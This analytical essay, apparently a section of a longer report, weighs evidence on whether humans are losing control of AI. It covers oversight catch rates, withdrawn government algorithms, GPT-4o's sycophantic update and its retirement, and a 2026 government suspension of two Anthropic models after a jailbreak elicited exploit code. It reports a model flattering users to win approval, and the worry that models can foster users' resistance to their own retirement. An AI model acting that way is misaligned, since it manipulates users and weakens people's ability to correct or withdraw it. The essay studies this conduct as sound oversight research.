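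De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still hear the calls and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well, which matters a great deal if reviewers gradually lose their skills. The tool showed no reasons for its scores. If it had displayed its inputs, workers might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

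More power to override automated decisions does not always improve them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. More overrides of that kind would be evidence that judges still had power, but not that they were catching errors.

The Allegheny case is good evidence that people can oversee algorithms, but weaker evidence against a gradual loss of control. The county had no competitors, the tool only gave advice, and the workers had time to look at each case. People who expect human decisions to become nominal by mid-century could also have predicted that experienced staff would overrule a new tool in 2017.

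### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 33% of the unemployed were in the third profile. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes the help available to them as very limited.

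Staff could change a profile, though the rules made this difficult. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work. Even so, GISWatch reports that for many staff the computer was the "ultimate decision maker." Others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some changed it to match what the unemployed person wanted.

The override rate is a poor measure of how often staff corrected the program. Changing a profile because the applicant asked for it counts as an override whether or not the profile was wrong. Some overrides may also have gone unrecorded, because staff conducted the interview that supplied the program's data. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers. A clerk who knew how the scoring worked could presumably have got the desired profile by choosing a different answer, and the case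 would then have been recorded as agreement with the program.

Research on why people defer to computers has mostly looked at their mental shortcuts. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish program, adds four influences on whether staff really oversee an algorithm: policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology. This supports the commenter's reply to Krueger, because staff may see that a profile is wrong and still have good reasons to leave it alone. It also means that governments can help by changing rules that make overrides difficult, which is easier than changing human psychology.

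### Approving what AI agents do

Hotline workers and prison staff handle cases one at a time, but people who use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using other software) may face hundreds of decisions in an afternoon. The best public data on how they cope is about Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble.

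An interruption is not necessarily a veto. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. Nobody measured how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

When the company's own staff used the agent, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The decline in interventions is ambiguous, because people who were catching every serious mistake would intervene less as the agent improved, and so would people who had stopped paying attention.

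Anthropic later ran what amounts to Krueger's test and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%), refused the command.

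Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is direct evidence that the catch rate can fall as people make more decisions, at least over a few hours.

The result calls for caution, partly because Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. It published the result while announcing that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team customers. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher in real work for manual approval to count as an effective veto.

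In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. A rejection may only mean that the user has changed their mind, but the higher rate suggests that people exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge. Perhaps users are giving up their veto over individual commands but keeping one over the agent's plans. A test with errors planted in the plans would show whether the second veto is effective.

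Removing the approval step could count for or against the scenarios. A believer will say that the human check had become nominal and that a company then dropped it because it slowed people down. Anthropic says that team and enterprise customers who adopt the automated check produce about 25% more code changes. If the check is the reason, a company that insists on manual approval is giving up a lot. A sceptic will point out that hardly anybody controls a complicated organisation by approving every step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that automated checks and limited permissions can support human control if people can still intervene where it matters.

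### Reviewers were missing things before

A low catch rate does not show that AI has weakened human judgement, because the rate may have been low all along. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), which reports a randomised experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes an earlier test at a major machine learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. Evidence that a human veto is decaying therefore has to include a measure of how well it worked before.

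AI can also help reviewers. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews for a 2025 conference, 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who did not know which reviews had been revised found them more informative. Longer, more informative reviews do not necessarily catch more errors, and in interviews and surveys these reviewers were concerned about fairness and accountability. If language models help reviewers catch more errors but reviewers could no longer do the job without them, the institution has a better veto but depends more on AI than before.

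### When the system is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

However, deferring to AI systems also becomes more reasonable as they improve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because reviewers do less of the thinking themselves and so are less able to notice when the system is wrong. It reports that human experts answer about 65% of GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, correctly. The strongest early version of GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% by 2026.

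Suppose such an expert reviews the system that is 94% accurate, and the two make mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, the system gets 6 wrong, and the expert knows the right answer to about 4 of those. But the expert also gets about 33 of the other 94 wrong. An expert who overruled the system at every disagreement would therefore correct about 4 errors and introduce about 33. It makes sense for the expert to defer nearly always, but an observer couldn't distinguish this from rubber-stamping.

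An expert can do better than the system if they have information it lacks or a way to check an answer without working it out again. The Allegheny workers, for example, had the original records. For some work, neither is available in time. Manheim and Homewood argue that a person watching in real time as an AI system changes complex software cannot meaningfully oversee it, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Tests can still catch some mistakes, but a person who approves each change as it happens cannot add much.

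### What would count against the second claim

The most useful observation would be that reviewers keep catching the same share of errors while they handle more decisions, the decisions come faster, and the system makes fewer mistakes. Each of these pressures makes it easier to stop checking. A high catch rate in a single year, on a slow system that is often wrong, is less useful because one would expect it early on whether or not humans gradually lose control.

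If reviewers kept catching deliberately planted errors for years after their work was automated, that would be hard to reconcile with human decisions becoming nominal. To test this, hospitals, insurers and software companies could measure their reviewers' catch rates before automating the work, then each plant about 200 errors a year for ten years. An error would count as caught only if the institution would have stopped the decision in time. The catch rate would have to stay within ten percentage points of its starting level or above it, with no rise in false alarms. The evidence would be stronger if the reviewers had joined after the system arrived and competing firms were saving money by dropping human review.

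Suppose, for illustration, that this result has a probability of 0.15 if a gradual loss-of-control scenario is true and 0.5 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3, which lowers a 20% probability for the scenario to about 7%. The second figure is only 0.5 because people who were firmly in charge might also decide to stop checking very accurate systems and control them in some other way. For the same reason, a falling catch rate would be weaker evidence for the scenario than it first appears.

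Organisations can start such tests now, long before AI does most of the work. Their main weakness, which will grow with time, is that humans devise the planted errors. Testers can always spoil a correct recommendation, however capable the system is, but the errors that a very capable system makes by itself may be harder to recognise. Reviewers could go on catching 90% of the planted errors while missing most of the real ones. They could also judge every option correctly while AI systems decide which options reach them.

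## Government algorithms that were withdrawn

Governments have sometimes stopped using an algorithm altogether, which goes further than a clerk rejecting one of its recommendations. These withdrawals bear on the third of the five claims, that deployments become too difficult to undo.

In a reversal, people stop using an AI system they had deployed and restore another way of doing the work. Many events that look like reversals lack one of these steps. If a city bans its police from using facial recognition before they have started, there is nothing to undo. An agency that pauses a system may switch it back on. An agency that repairs a faulty system still has it, and one that buys a similar product from another vendor depends on software as much as it did before.

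If a benefits office switches off its fraud model but no longer has staff who can assess claims, it has not recovered the ability it gave up.

### Two collections of cases

The Data Justice Lab, a research group, collected 61 cases in which public bodies paused or cancelled automated decision systems (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022, *Automating Public Services*). The group asked researchers and campaigners which cases they knew of, and searched news stories, government documents and other websites. Its research covered Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The research dates from 2020, so the cases predate today's AI systems, and some of the software was very simple.

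| When the system was stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| During development or investigation | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After implementation | 31 |
| Pre-emptive ban or moratorium | 18 |

At most, then, about half the cases are reversals. The true number is probably lower, because the 31 may include pauses and were counted regardless of what the agencies did next. However, many of the pre-emptive cases are bans on facial recognition, and Redden and colleagues note that some of the police forces may already have tried it.

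The most common factor was doubt within government about whether the system worked, which played a part in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, media investigations to 24, legal action to 19, and concerns within government about privacy, fairness or bias to 13. A case can have several factors, so the counts overlap. Nine of the 19 legal action cases were city councils passing bans. Of ten court challenges, eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in the other the agency dropped the system before a judge could review it.

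The figure for the media may be too high because the researchers used news coverage to find cases, which made them more likely to find the ones journalists had written about. They might have missed an agency that quietly dropped a bad tool.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms, including some used by companies. By the time of the study, 24 had led to what the paper calls abandonment. That 60% share doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed, because the researchers picked well-documented cases from a range of fields and stopped adding them when new ones no longer suggested new themes. Their definition of abandonment also includes decisions not to build a system, and they counted a product as abandoned if one user gave it up. PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, therefore counts even though dozens of American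 cities had contracts with the company. PredPol is also among the Data Justice Lab's cases, so combining the two collections would count some systems twice.

Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases, though a campaign may skip some or return to earlier ones:

1. Discovery: the public learns that a system exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard about it.
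2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home care nurses helped legal aid groups and researchers estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
3. Dissemination: critics take the evidence to a wider audience.
4. Dialogue: the system's owners respond, sometimes by attacking the critics.
5. Decision: the owners, a court or lawmakers decide whether to keep, repair or abandon the system.
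6. Death: the owners move to another way of working, and people who were harmed seek redress.

Some campaigns moved much faster than others. Oregon's child welfare agency halted a four-year pilot two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it. Consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems that organizations used on people who often did not know about them. Access for independent auditors and public notice before deployment also helped. New laws that banned a type of system worked faster than lawsuits under existing laws, which took years. In Idaho, lawyers spent about 2,000 hours on a case for people whose home care budgets had been cut by an algorithm.

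Software that other parts of a bureaucracy relied on was slower and harder to withdraw than a standalone chatbot. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get through Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Getting rid of it took three years, and when a court ruled against it, officials had to scramble to train human assessors. This was a real reversal, though a fairly difficult one. It also shows how the third claim could come true, because training assessors gets harder when fewer people remember how to do the job.

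In most cases where the system had already made decisions, its owners never reconsidered them. British exam boards were an exception. They had used an algorithm to adjust school leavers' grades, but after protests they withdrew all those grades and relied on teachers' assessments instead. Those assessments already existed, which must have made the reversal much easier.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and SyRI

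Three systems for detecting benefit fraud or overpayment appear among the Data Justice Lab's detailed case studies.

| | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) | SyRI (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 2015–2019 | 2013–2015 | 2014–2020 |
| Task | Calculating debts from averaged income | Deciding who had committed unemployment benefit fraud | Flagging people as possible fraud risks |
| What ended it | A government decision, after court action | Federal pressure and a lawsuit | A court ruling |
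| What followed | Officials needed other evidence of a debt | Staff checked for fraud manually | The ruling prescribed no replacement |

Robodebt's central error, as Austaxpolicy explains, was to assume that people on benefits had earned a steady income all year. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stop working and claim benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$500 a fortnight. The student therefore appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, despite earning nothing in that period. The student gets a bill for the supposed overpayment and has to prove it wrong.

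According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the Australian government used the robodebt scheme to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. People who received the bills could tell something was wrong, and campaigners and journalists publicised the problem. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it for almost three more years.

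During that time people had a limited veto. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunals struck down income averaging in many individual cases while the scheme carried on. Ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time, but a tribunal could only cancel the debt of the person who appealed, not stop the department from sending the same kind of bill to someone else.

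In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The next year it settled a class action and cancelled the debts. By June 2026, when a court approved another settlement, the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government incurred this cost by running Robodebt, not by withdrawing it. The relevant cost for the third claim is that of doing without the system, which was mainly income the government had no legal right to.

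The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, also left people accused of fraud to prove their innocence, and some who were falsely accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. Redden and colleagues report that the state's unemployment agency used it for two years despite known problems, and attribute its end to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. In 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring manual fraud detection. This is the clearest reversal of the three cases because lawmakers specified the alternative and the agency went back to it.

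SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Dutch campaigners challenged it in court, and in 2020 the judges found that it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. Johnson and colleagues describe the algorithm in this case as having falsely accused thousands of people, and also mention payments of €30,000 to families, but those details belong to a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits.

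The main objection to SyRI was that it violated people's privacy, and a more accurate system could have violated it just as much. The ruling is therefore some evidence that a society can give up an automated system because it conflicts with people's rights, even if the system might work. It is less clear how much the Dutch government lost by giving up SyRI, and a court does not restore one method of looking for fraud by forbidding another.

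In all three cases, people outside the agency had to force the decision. That counts in favour of courts, campaigners and the press, but public control took years to have an effect. Chin and colleagues point out that control always belongs to someone in particular. Australia's government could have ended Robodebt in 2016, but the people receiving the bills could not. For some, the harm was permanent. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

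### Two cases still open

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to people with almost no income. The government introduced it in 2020, during the pandemic, as the country's first large social grant to be fully digital. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how software checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases. Under rules adopted in 2022, people could apply only online, and the software's decision was often final. A bank deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or somebody else's money. The grant reached 16 million people at first, but only 5.6 million by 2022.

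The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants took the government to court, arguing that the database checks had an error rate of 33% and that officials rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those authorizing the automated checks, and ordered the government to accept applications in person.

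The government appealed after losing in court, and the automated checks have so far continued. Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

The government's argument at the hearing is close to the third claim. Damons (2026), in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reports that its lawyer called the online system the only practical way to handle so many applications. About 15 million people were on the system, and the lawyer said that replacing automation with human intervention would mean "administrative paralysis." This is at least plausible. If clerks spent ten minutes a month on each person, the work would take 2.5 million hours a month, or more than 15,000 full-time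 staff.

A government defending its own system has reasons to exaggerate, and money was a large part of the dispute. The Treasury objected to paying a higher grant to more people, which it estimated would cost up to R139 billion a year. Still, Michigan could return to manual checks, whereas this grant had never been run manually on anything like its present scale. Governments will probably create more programmes that exist only because software can run them, and these can be hard to reverse even if nobody has lost any skills.

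If the judges uphold the ruling and the government hires people to assess applications, that would be fairly strong evidence against the third claim. If the government adds help desks but keeps the automated checks, it will have repaired the system. If the government admits it cannot comply, that would be evidence for the claim.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is at a much earlier stage. In November, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that chooses which claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, staff should review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), it had stated that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That answer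 is compatible with the test, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and need not lead to a fraud investigation.

A test does not count as a reversal, but the department could commit now to conditions for dropping the model. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims staff reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against an expected 24%. The department could drop the model if, say, after a year no more than 20% of the claims it selects are incorrect, or if it wrongly selects one group of claimants much more often than others.

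An older DWP model suggests that the second condition would be harder to keep. Since 2022 the department has used machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances, which people can get while waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. It also flagged older claimants and non-UK nationals too often. The department weighed these disparities against the risk of fraud and kept the model. An oversight body looked into possible discrimination by nationality and took no further action, according to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The disparities would probably have been enough to end the model's use if it had been no better than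 chance.

### Do withdrawals show lasting control?

Governments have repeatedly withdrawn automated systems after people objected, which is a reason for optimism. Robodebt, a national programme, ended even though ministers had defended it for years. If people had already lost control, it would presumably have continued.

But in the gradual scenarios reversals become harder over time, so they could still have been common in 2019. An agency will usually drop a system when the trouble it causes outweighs its benefits plus the difficulty of replacing it. In about half of the Data Justice Lab's cases, officials doubted that the system worked, so the benefit of keeping it was small. Experienced staff were often still around, so replacing it was feasible. These cases provide little evidence about the third claim, which is about what happens when systems work well and the experienced staff have gone.

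None of these agencies had competitors, either. The pressure on them came from budgets, which is real but weaker.

Some withdrawals also leave the technology available to others. After the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, the company changed its name to Geolitica and dropped the phrase "predictive policing" from its slogan. SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and, according to Johnson and colleagues, still maintains versions of the algorithms. The withdrawal is evidence of Los Angeles's control over its own use of the product, but other cities could go on using much the same technology.

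Most of these cases therefore resemble the easy withdrawals in the earlier example, even sixty of which, with a shared explanation, lowered a 20% probability only to about 17%.

### The missing denominator

Nobody has a full list of the automated systems that governments have deployed, so the share that they withdrew is unknown. The most useful figure would be the share of systems with serious faults that were withdrawn, because governments usually have no reason to withdraw the others. It is also the hardest to calculate, since an agency that never looks for faults will not report any.

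The published cases leave out both faulty systems that stayed in use and faulty systems that agencies dropped without telling anyone, so the record could be biased in either direction. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners publicly explained why they had abandoned a system.

A public register of government algorithms would make reversals easier to measure. Redden and colleagues mention registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York, and one that France was preparing. Britain publishes records for some systems, and DWP's record of its advances model includes a description and the responsible team. To measure reversals, a register would need to cover every system and record when the agency started using it, when someone found a serious fault, when the agency withdrew it and what replaced it. It should also record how many employees could still do the work without the system.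 Agencies would have to keep the entries for retired systems, since a register of only current ones would omit every reversal. Independent auditors would also have to look for faults on a fixed schedule.

With these dates, researchers could estimate how long faulty systems survive. They should not simply divide withdrawals by the total, because some faults will be recent and agencies will not have had much time to respond. Suppose a register contains 100 systems with serious faults. Agencies withdraw 20 of them within a year of discovering the fault. Another 40 faults came to light only a year ago, so nobody yet knows what will happen to those systems in their second year. Agencies withdraw 12 of the remaining 40 in the second year. The share of faulty systems still in use after two years is then estimated as

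(1 − 20/100) × (1 − 12/40) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

so agencies withdraw an estimated 44% within two years. Simple division would give 32%, because it treats the 40 recent cases as if they had already survived a second year. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Repairs would need separate treatment, since an agency that has fixed a fault no longer has the same reason to withdraw the system.

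Comparing different periods would be most informative. If deployments are becoming harder to undo, agencies can be expected to withdraw a smaller share of faulty systems in the 2030s than in the 2020s, or to take longer to do it. Researchers would need about 100 faulty systems from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share withdrawn within three years. A large country might well have that many. Researchers would also have to compare systems that do similar work, because reversal would look easy in a decade when agencies mostly automated minor tasks.

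A steady withdrawal rate would count most heavily against the third claim if it held for systems that worked well apart from the fault and were used in offices where few people could still do the job by hand.

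## AI models that were recalled or restored

Unlike public agencies that drop faulty software, AI companies have rivals ready to take their customers, and their products reach far more people. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by August 2025 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Even so, OpenAI has withdrawn a popular model from those users, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide.

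### A flattering update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI admitted a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

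OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

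The update did well in offline tests, which use prepared questions and no real users. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so this one was a poor check on a model that OpenAI had just trained to earn thumbs-ups. No test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode to be trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers.

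By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback is evidence against two of the five claims, since OpenAI caught a proxy that had gone wrong and undid a deployment. The evidence is weak because Christiano expects people to repair proxies successfully for a while, and because the update was only days old and an earlier version was ready to replace it. OpenAI faced strong competition and gave up a version that trial users had liked, but keeping a model that it thought might endanger users' mental health would also have hurt the company.

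OpenAI has committed to blocking launches because of testers' concerns even when user trials look good. If it keeps that commitment, it should occasionally delay a model that users like. A published record of such delays would be better evidence than the rollback, because OpenAI stated the rule in advance and would probably lose revenue by following it.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day, without notice. One aim was to spare users from choosing among many models. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other programs send requests to a model.

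Many users were furious. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. He conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people (TechRadar, *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*) and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

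On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. However, 0.1% of 700 million users would be 700,000 people, and non-paying users had not been able to choose it. Business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the model remained in the API.

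The protest delayed the withdrawal by about six months. It is harder to say whether the protest shows human control or dependence. Customers made one of the world's most prominent companies reverse its decision in a day, which is the kind of explicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. Some complaints were about control itself. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to."

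Of the 1,482 protest posts examined in that paper, about 13% expressed practical dependence, for instance because GPT-4o was part of someone's work routine. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, and 6% expressed both, so roughly two-thirds expressed neither. However, people can depend on a product without writing about it, and those who post are not a random sample of users.

Other writers see the protest as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's concern that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that people attached to a model may experience even a safety fix as the loss of a companion. One user said the change "felt like an unwanted breakup," according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which also stresses that the company controlled access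 to a relationship its customers were paying for. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reports that Altman was also uneasy about how attached people had become.

Both readings can be true. Users had influence over OpenAI, and GPT-4o may have influenced what those users wanted. If AI systems increasingly shape people's demands, companies giving in to those demands is poor evidence against the influence-loss version. To help separate a considered preference from a habit, researchers could ask protesters a month or two after GPT-4o's retirement whether they still want it, and have them compare its answers with a newer model's without knowing which is which. If people still preferred GPT-4o under those conditions, that would be good evidence that their preference was considered.

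GPT-4o's return in August is mild evidence for the third claim, that deployments become too hard to undo. The obstacle was users' attachment, which can form in about a year without anyone losing a skill. The model's retirement in February is only weak evidence against the claim, because few people still chose it and newer models were available. The retirement does suggest that the difficulty of withdrawing a model depends partly on planning. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends announced schedules and a period in which people can use both models. OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o had neither and failed within a day. The second succeeded after six months of overlap.

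### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

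The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it with White House officials and the Treasury Secretary on 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

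The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order's legal grounds are a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might be diverted to foreign military intelligence.

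The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even someone in the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off, although the government had not explicitly ordered a global shutdown. The government's authority to require the licence was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who prompts Fable receives an answer but not the model itself, so it is unclear what Anthropic would be exporting.

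*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of why it happened. According to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. A source at the company told Axios that officials gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including several of its own older ones, and all eight could produce the same exploit code.

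Some suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies had not reviewed it.

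The officials' motive affects what the suspension is evidence of. If they stopped a useful product because they judged it too dangerous, they did something that should become rare in a gradual loss of control. If they wanted to punish a company, they showed that they had power over it, but not that they would use that power against a dangerous system whose owner they liked. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the shutdown was a false alarm, like a reviewer blocking a correct recommendation.

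On 26 June the department let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to major new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

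### Nineteen days without Fable

The government got a leading company to switch off its best models in under five hours. But people had been using Claude Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Someone who believes a gradual loss-of-control scenario would have expected a shutdown to work in these circumstances.

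Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over the order that had cut off its access to Fable. The complaint, which 凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026) relays from Bloomberg, called the harm immediate, irreparable and existential, arguing that Legion could never regain any lead it lost while Fable was unavailable. Legion had an incentive to describe the harm this way because it was asking a court to lift the order. Its competitors had lost Fable too, so it could have fallen behind only those that relied on other companies' models. Still, if the complaint is even partly right, competition can make a withdrawal harmful within days, before anyone has forgotten how to work without the product.

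Anthropic faced competitive pressure because it was racing OpenAI to sell shares to the public, but it did not withdraw Fable by choice. It had reportedly turned down requests to do so, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The case therefore tests whether a government can withstand competitive pressure. The head of one cybersecurity firm, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, argued that the United States "could not afford" a much longer restriction because China was advancing. Rozenshtein also thought that the government wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry.

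The lifting of the order seems to fit the fourth of the five claims, that limits on AI give way under competition. But the order may also have ended because it had done its job, since Anthropic had fixed the fault the government complained about. A case in which nobody could fix the fault would help distinguish the two explanations. A government would have resisted the competitive pressure if it kept such a model offline for a year while foreign companies sold similar ones, but not if it let the model back after three weeks.

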